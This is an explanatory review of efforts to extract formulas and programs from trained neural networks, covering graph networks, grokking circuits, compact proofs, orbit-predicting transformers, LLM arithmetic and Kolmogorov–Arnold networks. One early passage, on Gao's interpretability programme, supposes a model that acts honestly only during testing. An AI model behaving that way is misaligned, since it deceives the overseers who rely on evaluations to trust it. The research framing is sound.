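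The storage argument supports them if "explain" means describing everything briefly enough to remember. Their comparison with the weather is less discouraging than it sounds, though, because air obeys compact laws at the scale of pressure and temperature. Machta and colleagues describe when to expect such laws, and a gas meets the conditions unusually well because its molecules are nearly alike, they interact locally, and we observe only averages. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) adds that systems shaped by their own history and by feedback need more complicated theories and may be impractical to derive from their parts. Weights shaped by trillions of tokens seem more like those systems than like a gas.

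Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing the mechanism lets researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it only acts honestly during testing. He also thinks the field is making measurable progress, since researchers keep finding smaller circuits that still reproduce what a model does on a task. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about size is only a partial answer to this. Nobody can hold all of a large operating system in mind, but its engineers can explain any part of it when something breaks. A complete explanation of a network could likewise be far too long to read and still be useful, if each part makes sense on its own.

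Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks, and now choose a specific safety problem, use the simplest method that might help, and check whether it improves the result on a measurable task. This avoids the storage problem because they never need to describe most of the network. But they could miss a mechanism that none of their tasks involves, which is the kind of case that worries Gao.

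*From Observation to Insight* objects to both programmes as a route to scientific discovery. It argues that you can't simply extract explanatory structure after training, because ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having any. Its clearest example is the transformer that predicts orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law. The objection matters much less for understanding the network itself than for learning physics from it, because if a transformer uses a patchwork of wrong force laws, a correct explanation of it should list them.

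Much of this disagreement is about the shape of an accuracy–size front, the curve showing how much of a network's behaviour a description of a given length can reproduce. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, any description short enough to understand will reproduce only a little of that behaviour. Gao's programme depends on the curve continuing to improve as methods get better, while Nanda's needs only one description that is good enough for the task at hand.

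## What has been extracted from trained networks so far?

Researchers have extracted formulas and programs from several kinds of trained network, but nobody has drawn that curve for a large language model. Extraction has worked best on networks in which each component has one clear role, and worst on ordinary language models.

### Forces from a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained networks on simulations of four or eight particles that interact through gravity, electric charge, springs or other forces. The network had to predict each particle's acceleration from the particles' positions, velocities, masses and charges. It was a graph network, which works on pairs:

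1. One small neural network takes two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The program adds up the messages sent to each particle.
3. A second small network takes this total and the particle's own properties, and outputs the acceleration.

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces on a particle add up and then determine its acceleration. Nothing in the training requires a message to be a force, but a short argument shows why it often will be. Call the second network g and ignore mass. If a particle has one neighbour, g has to turn the message e₁ into the force f₁. If it has two, g has to turn e₁ + e₂ into f₁ + f₂. Therefore

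g(e₁ + e₂) = g(e₁) + g(e₂)

which makes g linear. If a message has as many numbers as a force (two for motion in a plane), g is also reversible, so each message is the force written in other coordinates. If a message has 100 numbers, g can ignore most of them and the messages needn't look like forces at all.

The results for springs in a plane fit this argument:

| Message | Prediction error | R² between messages and forces |
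|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| 2 numbers | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 0.045 | 1.00 |

All three networks predict about equally well, so their accuracy doesn't indicate which ones have readable messages. The penalty didn't always work. For charged particles, R² was 0.004 with the penalty, compared with 0.95 with two-number messages.

Cranmer and colleagues then ran Eureqa on one number of the message at a time. For springs with a resting length of 1, it returned

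0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where r is the distance between the particles and Δx and Δy are its components. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The true force is 2Δx(1 − 1/r) in one direction and 2Δy(1 − 1/r) in the other, so the message measures the force along a slanted line. For a force that switches on only beyond a distance of 2, Eureqa found the switch as well, because the operator library included an "if".

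Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with PySR and four force laws. They started with 100-number messages and, during training, gradually removed the numbers that varied least, until two were left. They recovered the right form for all eight message components, as they did with messages fixed at two numbers from the start. Some formulas had small extra constants or contained only one of Δx and Δy. With ordinary 100-number messages, they recovered four of the eight. They present pruning as a way to do this without having to know the number of dimensions in advance, but they don't explain what makes the pruning schedule stop at two.

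The extracted gravity formulas contain only the other particle's mass, while Newton's force law contains both masses. Tan and colleagues point out that the first network can calculate accelerations directly and the second can just pass them on. Training can't distinguish this from calculating forces and dividing by mass, so the extracted formulas describe accelerations.

### Formulas that outlast their networks

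Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the universe is at each of 215,854 simulated halos, given the other halos nearby. The trained network's messages had a single informative number, and the resulting formula was

excess density = C₁ + S/(C₂ + C₃M)

Here M is the halo's mass, the C's are fitted constants, and S is the sum of (C₄ + m)/(C₅ + (C₆d)^C₇) over the neighbours, where m is a neighbour's mass and d its distance. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that adds up the mass within a fixed radius. Cranmer and colleagues chose that simpler formula themselves, and it has three constants while the new one has seven, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

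A better result came from training a new network without the densest 20% of halos. The formula extracted from it had the same form as before.

| | Error on training halos | Error on the hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fits the training halos less well than the network it came from does, but its accuracy hardly drops on the new ones. Tan and colleagues saw something similar with the chaotic Lorenz system. Their network predicted its own training trajectory with about half the error of the extracted equations, but the equations did better on average over 200 new trajectories.

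Extraction can also return something that the researchers built into the training. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings from a cooling rod and extracted sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), very close to the true sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). But the training also penalised the network for violating the heat equation, so the formula is a solution to a law that they had already supplied.

### How a network adds on a clock

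People design the structure of graph networks, but in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found a compact method in a small transformer that nobody had designed to contain one. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network first memorised its training examples, and much later began to answer unseen ones correctly.

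We can follow its method on a clock with seven hours, where 5 + 4 = 2. The network places each number on a circle, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine:

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| 4 | −0.901 | −0.434 |

The standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum then give

cos = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223
sin = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

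which is the point at 102.9°, the position of 2. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. The network therefore uses five circles on which the numbers appear in different orders, so that an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far away on another. Its score for c is roughly

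Σ αₖ·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with five values of k and five weights αₖ. This accounts for 95% of the variance in the outputs of a network with more than 200,000 weights.

Fitting a formula to the network's inputs and outputs would not have revealed this mechanism. Given a library with a remainder operator, PySR should return (a + b) mod 113, which is shorter than the sum of cosines and predicts perfectly, but leaves out the circles the network uses. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the weights and activations. They tested their explanation by removing frequencies from the network, which failed without the five they had identified but still worked well when they removed the others.

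Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks trained on the same task can learn different methods, which is why looking inside them matters. Some use another method, called the "pizza", which begins by averaging the two points. For 5 and 4 the average lies at 231.4°, and doubling that angle gives 102.9° again. For 6 and 3, which have the same sum, the average lies at the same angle but much closer to the centre, at a distance of 0.22 rather than 0.90. The pizza method therefore gives less confident answers for some pairs than for others, while the "clock" method treats all pairs alike. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights can determine which method it learns, and some networks run several in parallel.

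### Using proofs to test an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a test of whether an explanation really compresses a network. They use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate, then see how short the proof is.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. With four numbers, each one of 64 values, there are 16.8 million possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but each extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer. A far shorter proof can start from the explanation that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. The proof checks these two claims against the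 weights and works out how often they guarantee a right answer. This gives only a lower bound on the accuracy, and anything the explanation leaves out weakens the bound.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for every irregularity, and the worst cases add up even when the real errors mostly cancel.

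For modular addition, the hard part to shorten was the block of the transformer that processes each position separately. Researchers knew what it had to output, but a proof still had to check it on every pair of inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked out how the block doubles the angle in the pizza method. It approximates an integral:

∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ))·cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2θ)

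where φ goes once around the circle. Each unit in the block supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. For the average of 5 and 4, θ is 231.4° and the exact answer is −0.148. Eight equally spaced rectangles give −0.124 and sixteen give −0.143. Yip and colleagues could then bound the error of the whole block in a time proportional to its number of weights, without trying every pair.

### Turning weights into programs

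*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, suggested a more ambitious use of proofs. A neural network would learn a task, and an AI system would then rewrite what the network had learned as ordinary code and prove that the code met a specification. People would run this code instead of the network. They wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote the proof, because even a proof that is hard to find is easy to check.

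MIPS, by Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues (2024), tries the rewriting step on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. To decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, for example, a network needs only two hidden states. MIPS looks for such a set of states, labels them with whole numbers, tabulates how each input changes them, and searches for a short formula that matches the table. Here that could be

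new state = state + bit − 2·state·bit

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write programs for the same tasks. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed.

Transformers are harder because they usually store many features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this with a modified design, the Discrete Transformer, in which every stored number is a separate variable that later layers can't overwrite. By the end of training, each attention head copies a value from a single position, and each small arithmetic unit reads two variables. Their program tests whether a head always looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value, then runs PySR on the arithmetic units and joins the pieces into Python code.

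The task of deciding whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1 shows what comes out. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57(y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

Multiplying this out gives 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006. Rounding the coefficients leaves x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right when x and y are bits. The formula becomes readable only after these steps because the network had spread a simple rule over several constants.

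The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and MIPS on 21. These rates are much higher than MIPS's 32 out of 62 because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's ordinary operators can't express, and only three of MIPS's 30 failures remain in their set. The Discrete Transformer also failed on one of those three, simulating a magnetic force, with an accuracy of 2%. Unlike MIPS, it can handle tasks with continuous values, and it had low errors on all five that Zhang and colleagues tried.

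Changing the network's design changed the program it learned. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally calculated y + max(0, x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic units, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number and copy it. Both programs are correct, so the data don't determine a single algorithm. The method requires training a restricted transformer from the start, so it can't be applied to existing ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer.

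### The transformer that predicted orbits

An ordinary transformer can predict a physical system very well without yielding a law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, to output the gravitational force on each planet. If the model already used Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy to learn. They ran PySR on the predicted strength of the force, with the two masses and the distance r as inputs, for five different samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, including

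cos(cos(2.19m₁))
sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first equation doesn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true positions, velocities and masses, PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

These five formulas describe the transformer's answers after fine-tuning on a different task, so they shouldn't be read as laws of gravity that it uses to predict orbits. PySR also returns a formula even when the data follow no short law, and an arbitrary formula may well change from sample to sample. The experiment does show that the model hadn't learned anything that made Newton's force easy to produce. In a broader test that supported this result, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 made-up quantities that depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it often gave different answers for nearly identical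 situations.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own token. The model started training without any information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the trained model, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of position from its tokens had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't locate two bodies accurately can't calculate the distance between them or the square of that distance.

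In small experiments on sine waves, the error in this learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues' preferred solution is to drop the bins and give the model the coordinates themselves. Small errors then build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, and they reduce this by adding noise to the positions it sees in training.

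The other change was to limit how far back the model can look. Newton's law needs only the last two positions, measured from the Sun:

next ≈ 2·(current) − (previous) − (GM/r³)·(current)·(Δt)²

where Δt is the time between readings. Liu and colleagues report that a model restricted to recent positions developed an internal representation of the force. With a long history, it instead fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it. That is a compact law as well, though it is Kepler's rather than Newton's, and a test that looks only for forces would miss it.

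This reply shows that a transformer can learn Newton's law, but under easier conditions than those in the original study. Its data have one planet per system and the same value of GM throughout. If the Sun's mass varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to predict the third. Limiting the model to a short history also helps it substantially, because someone has to know or guess that the recent past is sufficient.

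### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, without being specially designed for it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers in a way that resembles the clock method. Each number has a position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and another component that grows steadily with the number.

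In 47 + 38, for example, the two numbers are at 252° and 288° on the circle that repeats every 10. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle that repeats every 100, the numbers are at 169.2° and 136.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations with values calculated from these circles, and the models could often still add, so the circles aren't just a pattern in the data. But they couldn't determine exactly how the models get from the circles for the two inputs to those for the sum. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had instead described arithmetic in language models as a large collection of rules of thumb, applied by units that, for example, respond when a result falls within a certain range. Both accounts could be partly right, since circles describe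 how a model stores numbers and rules of thumb could be how it combines them.

Tan and colleagues treated a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as a closed box. They asked it arithmetic questions, extracted the final number from each reply and ran PySR on the results. For multiplication, the selected formula was

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))

For 484 × 726, the second term changes the answer from 351,384 to about 351,219. The sine in this term repeats every 6.28, which matches none of the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, so it is probably unrelated to them. A simpler explanation is that the model usually multiplies correctly but sometimes makes mistakes, and PySR fitted some of those mistakes with the functions in its library, which included sine and 1/x but nothing for digits or carrying. The correct formula was on the accuracy–size front for multiplication, addition and converting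 temperatures, but PySR's selection score ranked another formula higher each time.

The exception was counting the 1s in a six-digit binary string, where the front didn't include the right formula. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in strings of arbitrary length. Those proofs don't explain errors here, because a transformer could store the answers for all 64 six-digit strings in a table.

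### A faster layer with no explanation

In their last experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B with formulas. They worked on the block in each layer that processes each position separately, which has about 41 million weights and turns 1,536 numbers into another 1,536. PySR can't search over that many variables, so they first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept 32 directions for the inputs and 8 for the outputs, and PySR fitted 8 formulas with up to 32 variables each.

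They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It was 10.79 before any changes. To separate the effects of compression and formulas, they also ran the original blocks with compressed inputs and outputs. A third version skipped the blocks entirely. These are the increases in perplexity:

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Compression only | Skipped |
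|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

With one block changed, compression alone does as much damage as compression and formulas together. So almost all of the loss comes from reducing the block to 32 inputs and 8 outputs, rather than from replacing 41 million weights with formulas. But as the last column shows, removing the block altogether worsens the result by only 0.57, and the formulas recover about a fifth of that. The formulas describe the compressed block well, but compression keeps only a small part of what the original block does.

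Tan and colleagues also replaced the blocks in order of how little damage each one caused, so the experiment used the easiest ones. In the second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. With several blocks replaced, however, the formulas did better than the original blocks with the same compression. Perhaps simple formulas are less sensitive to the errors that earlier replacements introduce.

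The modified model is faster, by 2.4% with one block replaced and 18.7% with seven. Tan and colleagues say that all seven versions offer a competitive balance of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their own measurements don't support this beyond four blocks. With five replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes about 5,300 tokens a second, while the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity and processes about 6,050. (The two models cut text into tokens differently, so even this comparison is rough.)

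Even a formula that replaced a block without any loss wouldn't explain the block. Each of the 32 inputs is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, and nobody knows what those sums represent. The size of the formulas also excludes the roughly 61,000 coefficients needed for the compression. In the particle simulations, a reader could recognise r as a distance and m₂ as a mass, and could check the formula against Newton's law. A reader can't do this with a formula relating the third output direction of layer 15 to its seventh and twentieth input directions. Explaining the block would require finding out what those directions represent, then changing one inside the model and checking whether the model's text changes as the formula predicts.

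## Can Kolmogorov–Arnold networks be read as formulas?

Formulas extracted from an ordinary network are hard to interpret partly because each unit mixes many inputs. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, is built from curves that a person can plot and try to identify as known functions. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the current design. People can read a KAN as a formula when its training data come from a short formula that suits the design. The evidence is weaker for KANs trained on real scientific problems, and weaker still for converting an ordinary network into a readable one.

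### A theorem about adding curves

In the 1950s, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded region, can be built exactly from addition and continuous functions of one variable. For n inputs, each between 0 and 1,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n and q from 1 to 2n + 1. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Even multiplication needs no operation of its own, since x·y = exp(ln x + ln y) for positive numbers.

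The theorem replaces a function of 20 variables with 861 curves, each depending on one variable, but it guarantees only that these curves are continuous. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, objected that the inner functions can be too irregular for a network to learn. They can even be fractal, with new wiggles at every magnification, and the theorem is false if you require them to be smooth.

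Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that a network only needs to approximate these jagged functions, and proved that sums of standard network units can do so as closely as you like. This helps with prediction but doesn't make the network easier to read as a formula, because a close approximation to a jagged curve is also jagged.

Liu and colleagues instead dropped the theorem's two-layer structure. They argue that most functions in science are smooth and consist of a few simple steps. For example,

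exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

takes three layers of smooth curves (squares, then sines, then an exponential), and may have no smooth two-layer version. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers and did poorly on scientific problems.

The original theorem doesn't cover these deeper networks. Liu and colleagues proved that if a function has a smooth representation of this kind, doubling the number of pieces in each curve can cut the error by a factor of about 16, however many inputs there are. In their test, the factor was closer to 8. The proof assumes that a smooth representation exists, so it doesn't answer Girosi and Poggio's objection for functions that lack one.

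### Curves on the connections

A KAN replaces each weight of an ordinary network with a learned curve, and its units only add. The curve is mostly a spline, a chain of short cubic pieces that join smoothly:

φ(x) = w₁·x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w₂·spline(x)

The first term is a fixed smooth function that makes training easier. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and the shape of the spline.

More pieces let a curve follow finer detail, but with too many it starts to fit quirks of the training data. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with 15 curves on 1,000 data points. Its error on new data was lowest at about 50 pieces per curve and then rose. At 67 pieces, the network would have about as many adjustable constants as data points.

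### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues illustrate the extraction procedure with data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a network that has two inputs, five middle units and one output, for a total of 15 curves.

1. **Train with a sparsity penalty.** The penalty has two parts. One is the total size of the curves, where a curve's size is its average absolute value over the data. The other is their entropy, which is low when a few curves account for most of the total. Two curves of size 0.5 have the same total size as one curve of size 1, but their entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. Without the entropy term, Liu and colleagues got many duplicate curves.
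2. **Prune.** The program deletes a middle unit unless its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have a size above 0.01. Here four of the five units go, leaving three curves.
3. **Match.** For each function f on a list, the program finds the version c·f(ax + b) + d that is closest to the curve. The user picks a function by eye or accepts the one with the highest R².
4. **Refit.** Training continues with the chosen functions fixed, so that only the constants change.

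The constants a, b, c and d are necessary because many sets of curves give the same output. The pruned network might look like this, where s is the sum at the middle unit:

```
x --[ 0.5·sin(πx) + 0.2 ]--+
                           |
                          (+)--[ exp(2s − 0.4) ]-- output
                           |
y --[ 0.5·y² ]-------------+
```

For x = 0.25 and y = 0.6, the first two curves give 0.554 and 0.180, so their sum, s, is 0.734 and the output is exp(1.067), or 2.91. The original formula gives the same answer. After refitting, Liu and colleagues got 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)), and the error fell to the limit of the computer's precision, which strongly suggests that the formula was right.

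Even in this favourable example, an unlucky random seed led pruning to leave a larger network than necessary. The result also depends on the list of candidate functions, as in any symbolic regression. If a function isn't on the list, such as a Bessel function (a wavy function common in physics), the KAN can still learn it numerically. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage over symbolic regression, although the user then has a graph instead of a formula.

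A KAN can also express a familiar formula in an unfamiliar way. One KAN multiplied x and y using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Another learned the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with two layers, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to need five. They point out that the rule equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. That form needs only one middle unit, but their smallest accurate network had two, so it probably used a different form.

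### How much did the user do?

Liu and colleagues trained KANs on 15 special functions with two inputs, including Bessel functions. In their table of best results, the KAN had a lower error than the ordinary network on all 15. Training and pruning determined the network's shape, leaving little for the user to do. The test measured accuracy and produced no formulas. On equations from Feynman's lectures, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate.

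Mathematicians describe a knot with many numbers, some algebraic and some geometric. A team at DeepMind predicted one of the algebraic numbers, the signature, with 78.0% accuracy using a network of about 300,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues later reached 81.6% with a KAN of about 200 parameters. A group at Georgia Tech then reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters, so much of the reduction in size did not require a KAN.

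The formulas needed more help. DeepMind's researchers had found that the signature closely follows λμ₁/(μ₁² + μ₂²), where λ, μ₁ and μ₂ are geometric measurements. This formula predicts the signature with 83.1% accuracy. The best automatic formula from a KAN scored 84.0%, but it was a long tangle of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, they got

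4.76λμ₁ / (3.09μ₂ + 6.05μ₁² + 3.54μ₂²)

which scored 82.8% and resembles the human formula. They also trained 200 KANs to look for any relation among 18 knot measurements. The networks found three groups of related measurements, all of them already known.

In some irregular materials, an electron stays near one place instead of spreading out. Liu and colleagues looked for the boundary between these two behaviors in three models where theorists already knew the boundary. They describe the work as if a hypothetical student were making the choices.

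In the first model, the student fixes two of the three curves in advance and learns the remaining one as a graph. In the second, she sees that most curves look straight or quadratic and allows only those two shapes. Dividing the resulting equation by 22.6 gives

0.07E² + 0.93αE + 0.03E + 0.16α² + 0.04α + 2λ − 2.41 = 0

where E is the electron's energy, and α and λ are settings of the model. The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. You can get there by dropping the four smallest terms and rounding the other numbers, but someone who didn't know the answer would have little reason to round 2.41 to 2.

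The third boundary is E + e^p = λ·cosh(p), where p is another setting. The automatic formula is again long and nested. When the student guesses that cosh is involved, the resulting formula still has the wrong form, but it classifies 96.6% of cases correctly, compared with 98.6% for the true boundary.

Liu and colleagues argue that this kind of collaboration is better than ordinary symbolic regression, which often returns nothing useful and gives the user no way to intervene. A plotted curve can suggest what to try next, but these demonstrations can't show how well a user would do without a known answer to aim for.

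### Equal parameters and equal compute

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary neural networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) of matching size. The MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. Neither type was consistently better on the other text dataset.

KANs did better at fitting formulas. With equal numbers of parameters, they had lower error on seven of eight formulas. With equal computation, they had lower error on two, higher error on one and roughly equal error on the rest.

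The two comparisons differ because splines take more arithmetic to calculate. By Yu and colleagues' count, a connection with a five-piece cubic spline has 11 constants and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, while an ordinary connection has one weight and takes two operations. So a KAN does roughly 12 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Liu and colleagues had reported that KANs train about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks of equal size, and considered this mainly an engineering problem.

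Yu and colleagues then replaced the fixed activation functions in ordinary networks with learned splines. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas, so the accuracy seems to come from learning the curves, wherever they sit in the network.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on nine of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently more accurate, although the best KAN was much smaller. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. On its physics problem, a KAN clearly beat an ordinary network with default settings, but the gap nearly vanished when the ordinary network was well tuned. The winner then depended on whether the researchers limited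 passes through the data or computing time.

### When a parabola looks like a cosine

A KAN can fit the data well and still yield a bad formula, because a learned spline can be matched to the wrong symbolic function. Suppose the true curve is y² for y between −1 and 1. The function 200 − 200·cos(0.1y) matches it with an R² of about 0.999999 and differs from it by less than 0.001 over that range. If the spline's errors are slightly larger than this difference, they can determine which of the two functions fits the spline better.

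Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, blame the practice of matching each curve separately. Their alternative puts a candidate function into the network, retrains everything for 100 steps and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying all 25 functions on the list, which takes 2,500 training steps, it keeps the best one and moves on to another curve.

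They tested both approaches on ten Feynman equations while varying the network's width, the sparsity penalty and the amount of pruning. The biggest improvement was on the law of friction, F = μN, where the median squared error fell from 9.49 with the standard procedure to 0.021 with the other. If both inputs range from 1 to 5, as most do in that collection, those errors correspond to R² values of about 0.63 and 0.999. In a typical run, the standard procedure failed badly on the product of two numbers, even though the network included units that multiply.

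Results also varied with the random seed. On the formula for kinetic energy, the standard procedure had an average squared error of 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. The new method averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39. These are large gains, but Sovrano and colleagues measured prediction error rather than exact recovery of the formulas, and they used the same 25 functions throughout.

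Their faster version starts with a weighted mixture of all 25 functions on every connection and gradually removes the less useful ones. With the standard settings, it produced no usable result on two of the ten equations, possibly because it discarded functions too early.

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes another way to push the curves toward listed functions during training. The tests used ten standard formulas and three network shapes. Curves from networks trained this way matched listed functions better than a plain KAN's in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66. But these networks were less accurate, reaching the error target in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 29 for plain KANs.

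Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) automate the whole process in *KAN-SR*. They report recovering equations from Matsubara and colleagues' remade Feynman datasets about as well as the earlier programs, or better. But before fitting a KAN, their program can try a set of simple products and fractions, then split the problem using AI Feynman's tests for symmetry and separability. The KAN may therefore have only an easy piece left to fit, or nothing at all, so the overall recovery rate is weak evidence of how readable KANs are.

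### A failure that was the right formula

*Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares a KAN directly with PySR. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula gives the masses of a family of particles that includes the proton and neutron:

M = M₀ + bY + c·(I(I + 1) − Y²/4)

I and Y are numbers that physicists assign to each particle, and M₀, b and c are constants. The paper gives a typical error of 1.10 MeV (a unit of mass) for the KAN and 3.18 for PySR. When PySR also received inputs such as I² and I(I + 1), its error fell to 0.75.

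From I and Y alone, PySR returned M = 80.0I² − 189.5Y + 1111.5. The paper treats this as an empirical expression and not the law. For these particles, however, the two are the same:

| Particles | I | Y | I(I + 1) − Y²/4 | 2I² | PySR's mass | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton, neutron | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 942.0 | 939 |
| Λ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1111.5 | 1116 |
| Σ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1191.5 | 1193 |
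| Ξ | 1/2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1321.0 | 1318 |

PySR's formula is the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula with c = 40. Its constants are the best possible, since no choice of M₀, b and c brings the error on these four masses below 3.18. If the KAN's error of 1.10 refers to the same masses, its formula can't be the Gell-Mann–Okubo law. The two forms differ for other families of particles, but a program can't tell them apart from these four masses.

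### Starting from an ordinary network

All of these experiments train a new network. To understand an existing language model this way, a researcher would need to convert its ordinary weights into a Kolmogorov–Arnold network.

Liu and colleagues tried something close to this with a hybrid that keeps the weights but replaces each unit's fixed function with a learned spline. The hybrid can start from a trained ordinary network. In one test, they converted a network that had learned to reproduce an image and trained it further, which improved the reproduction.

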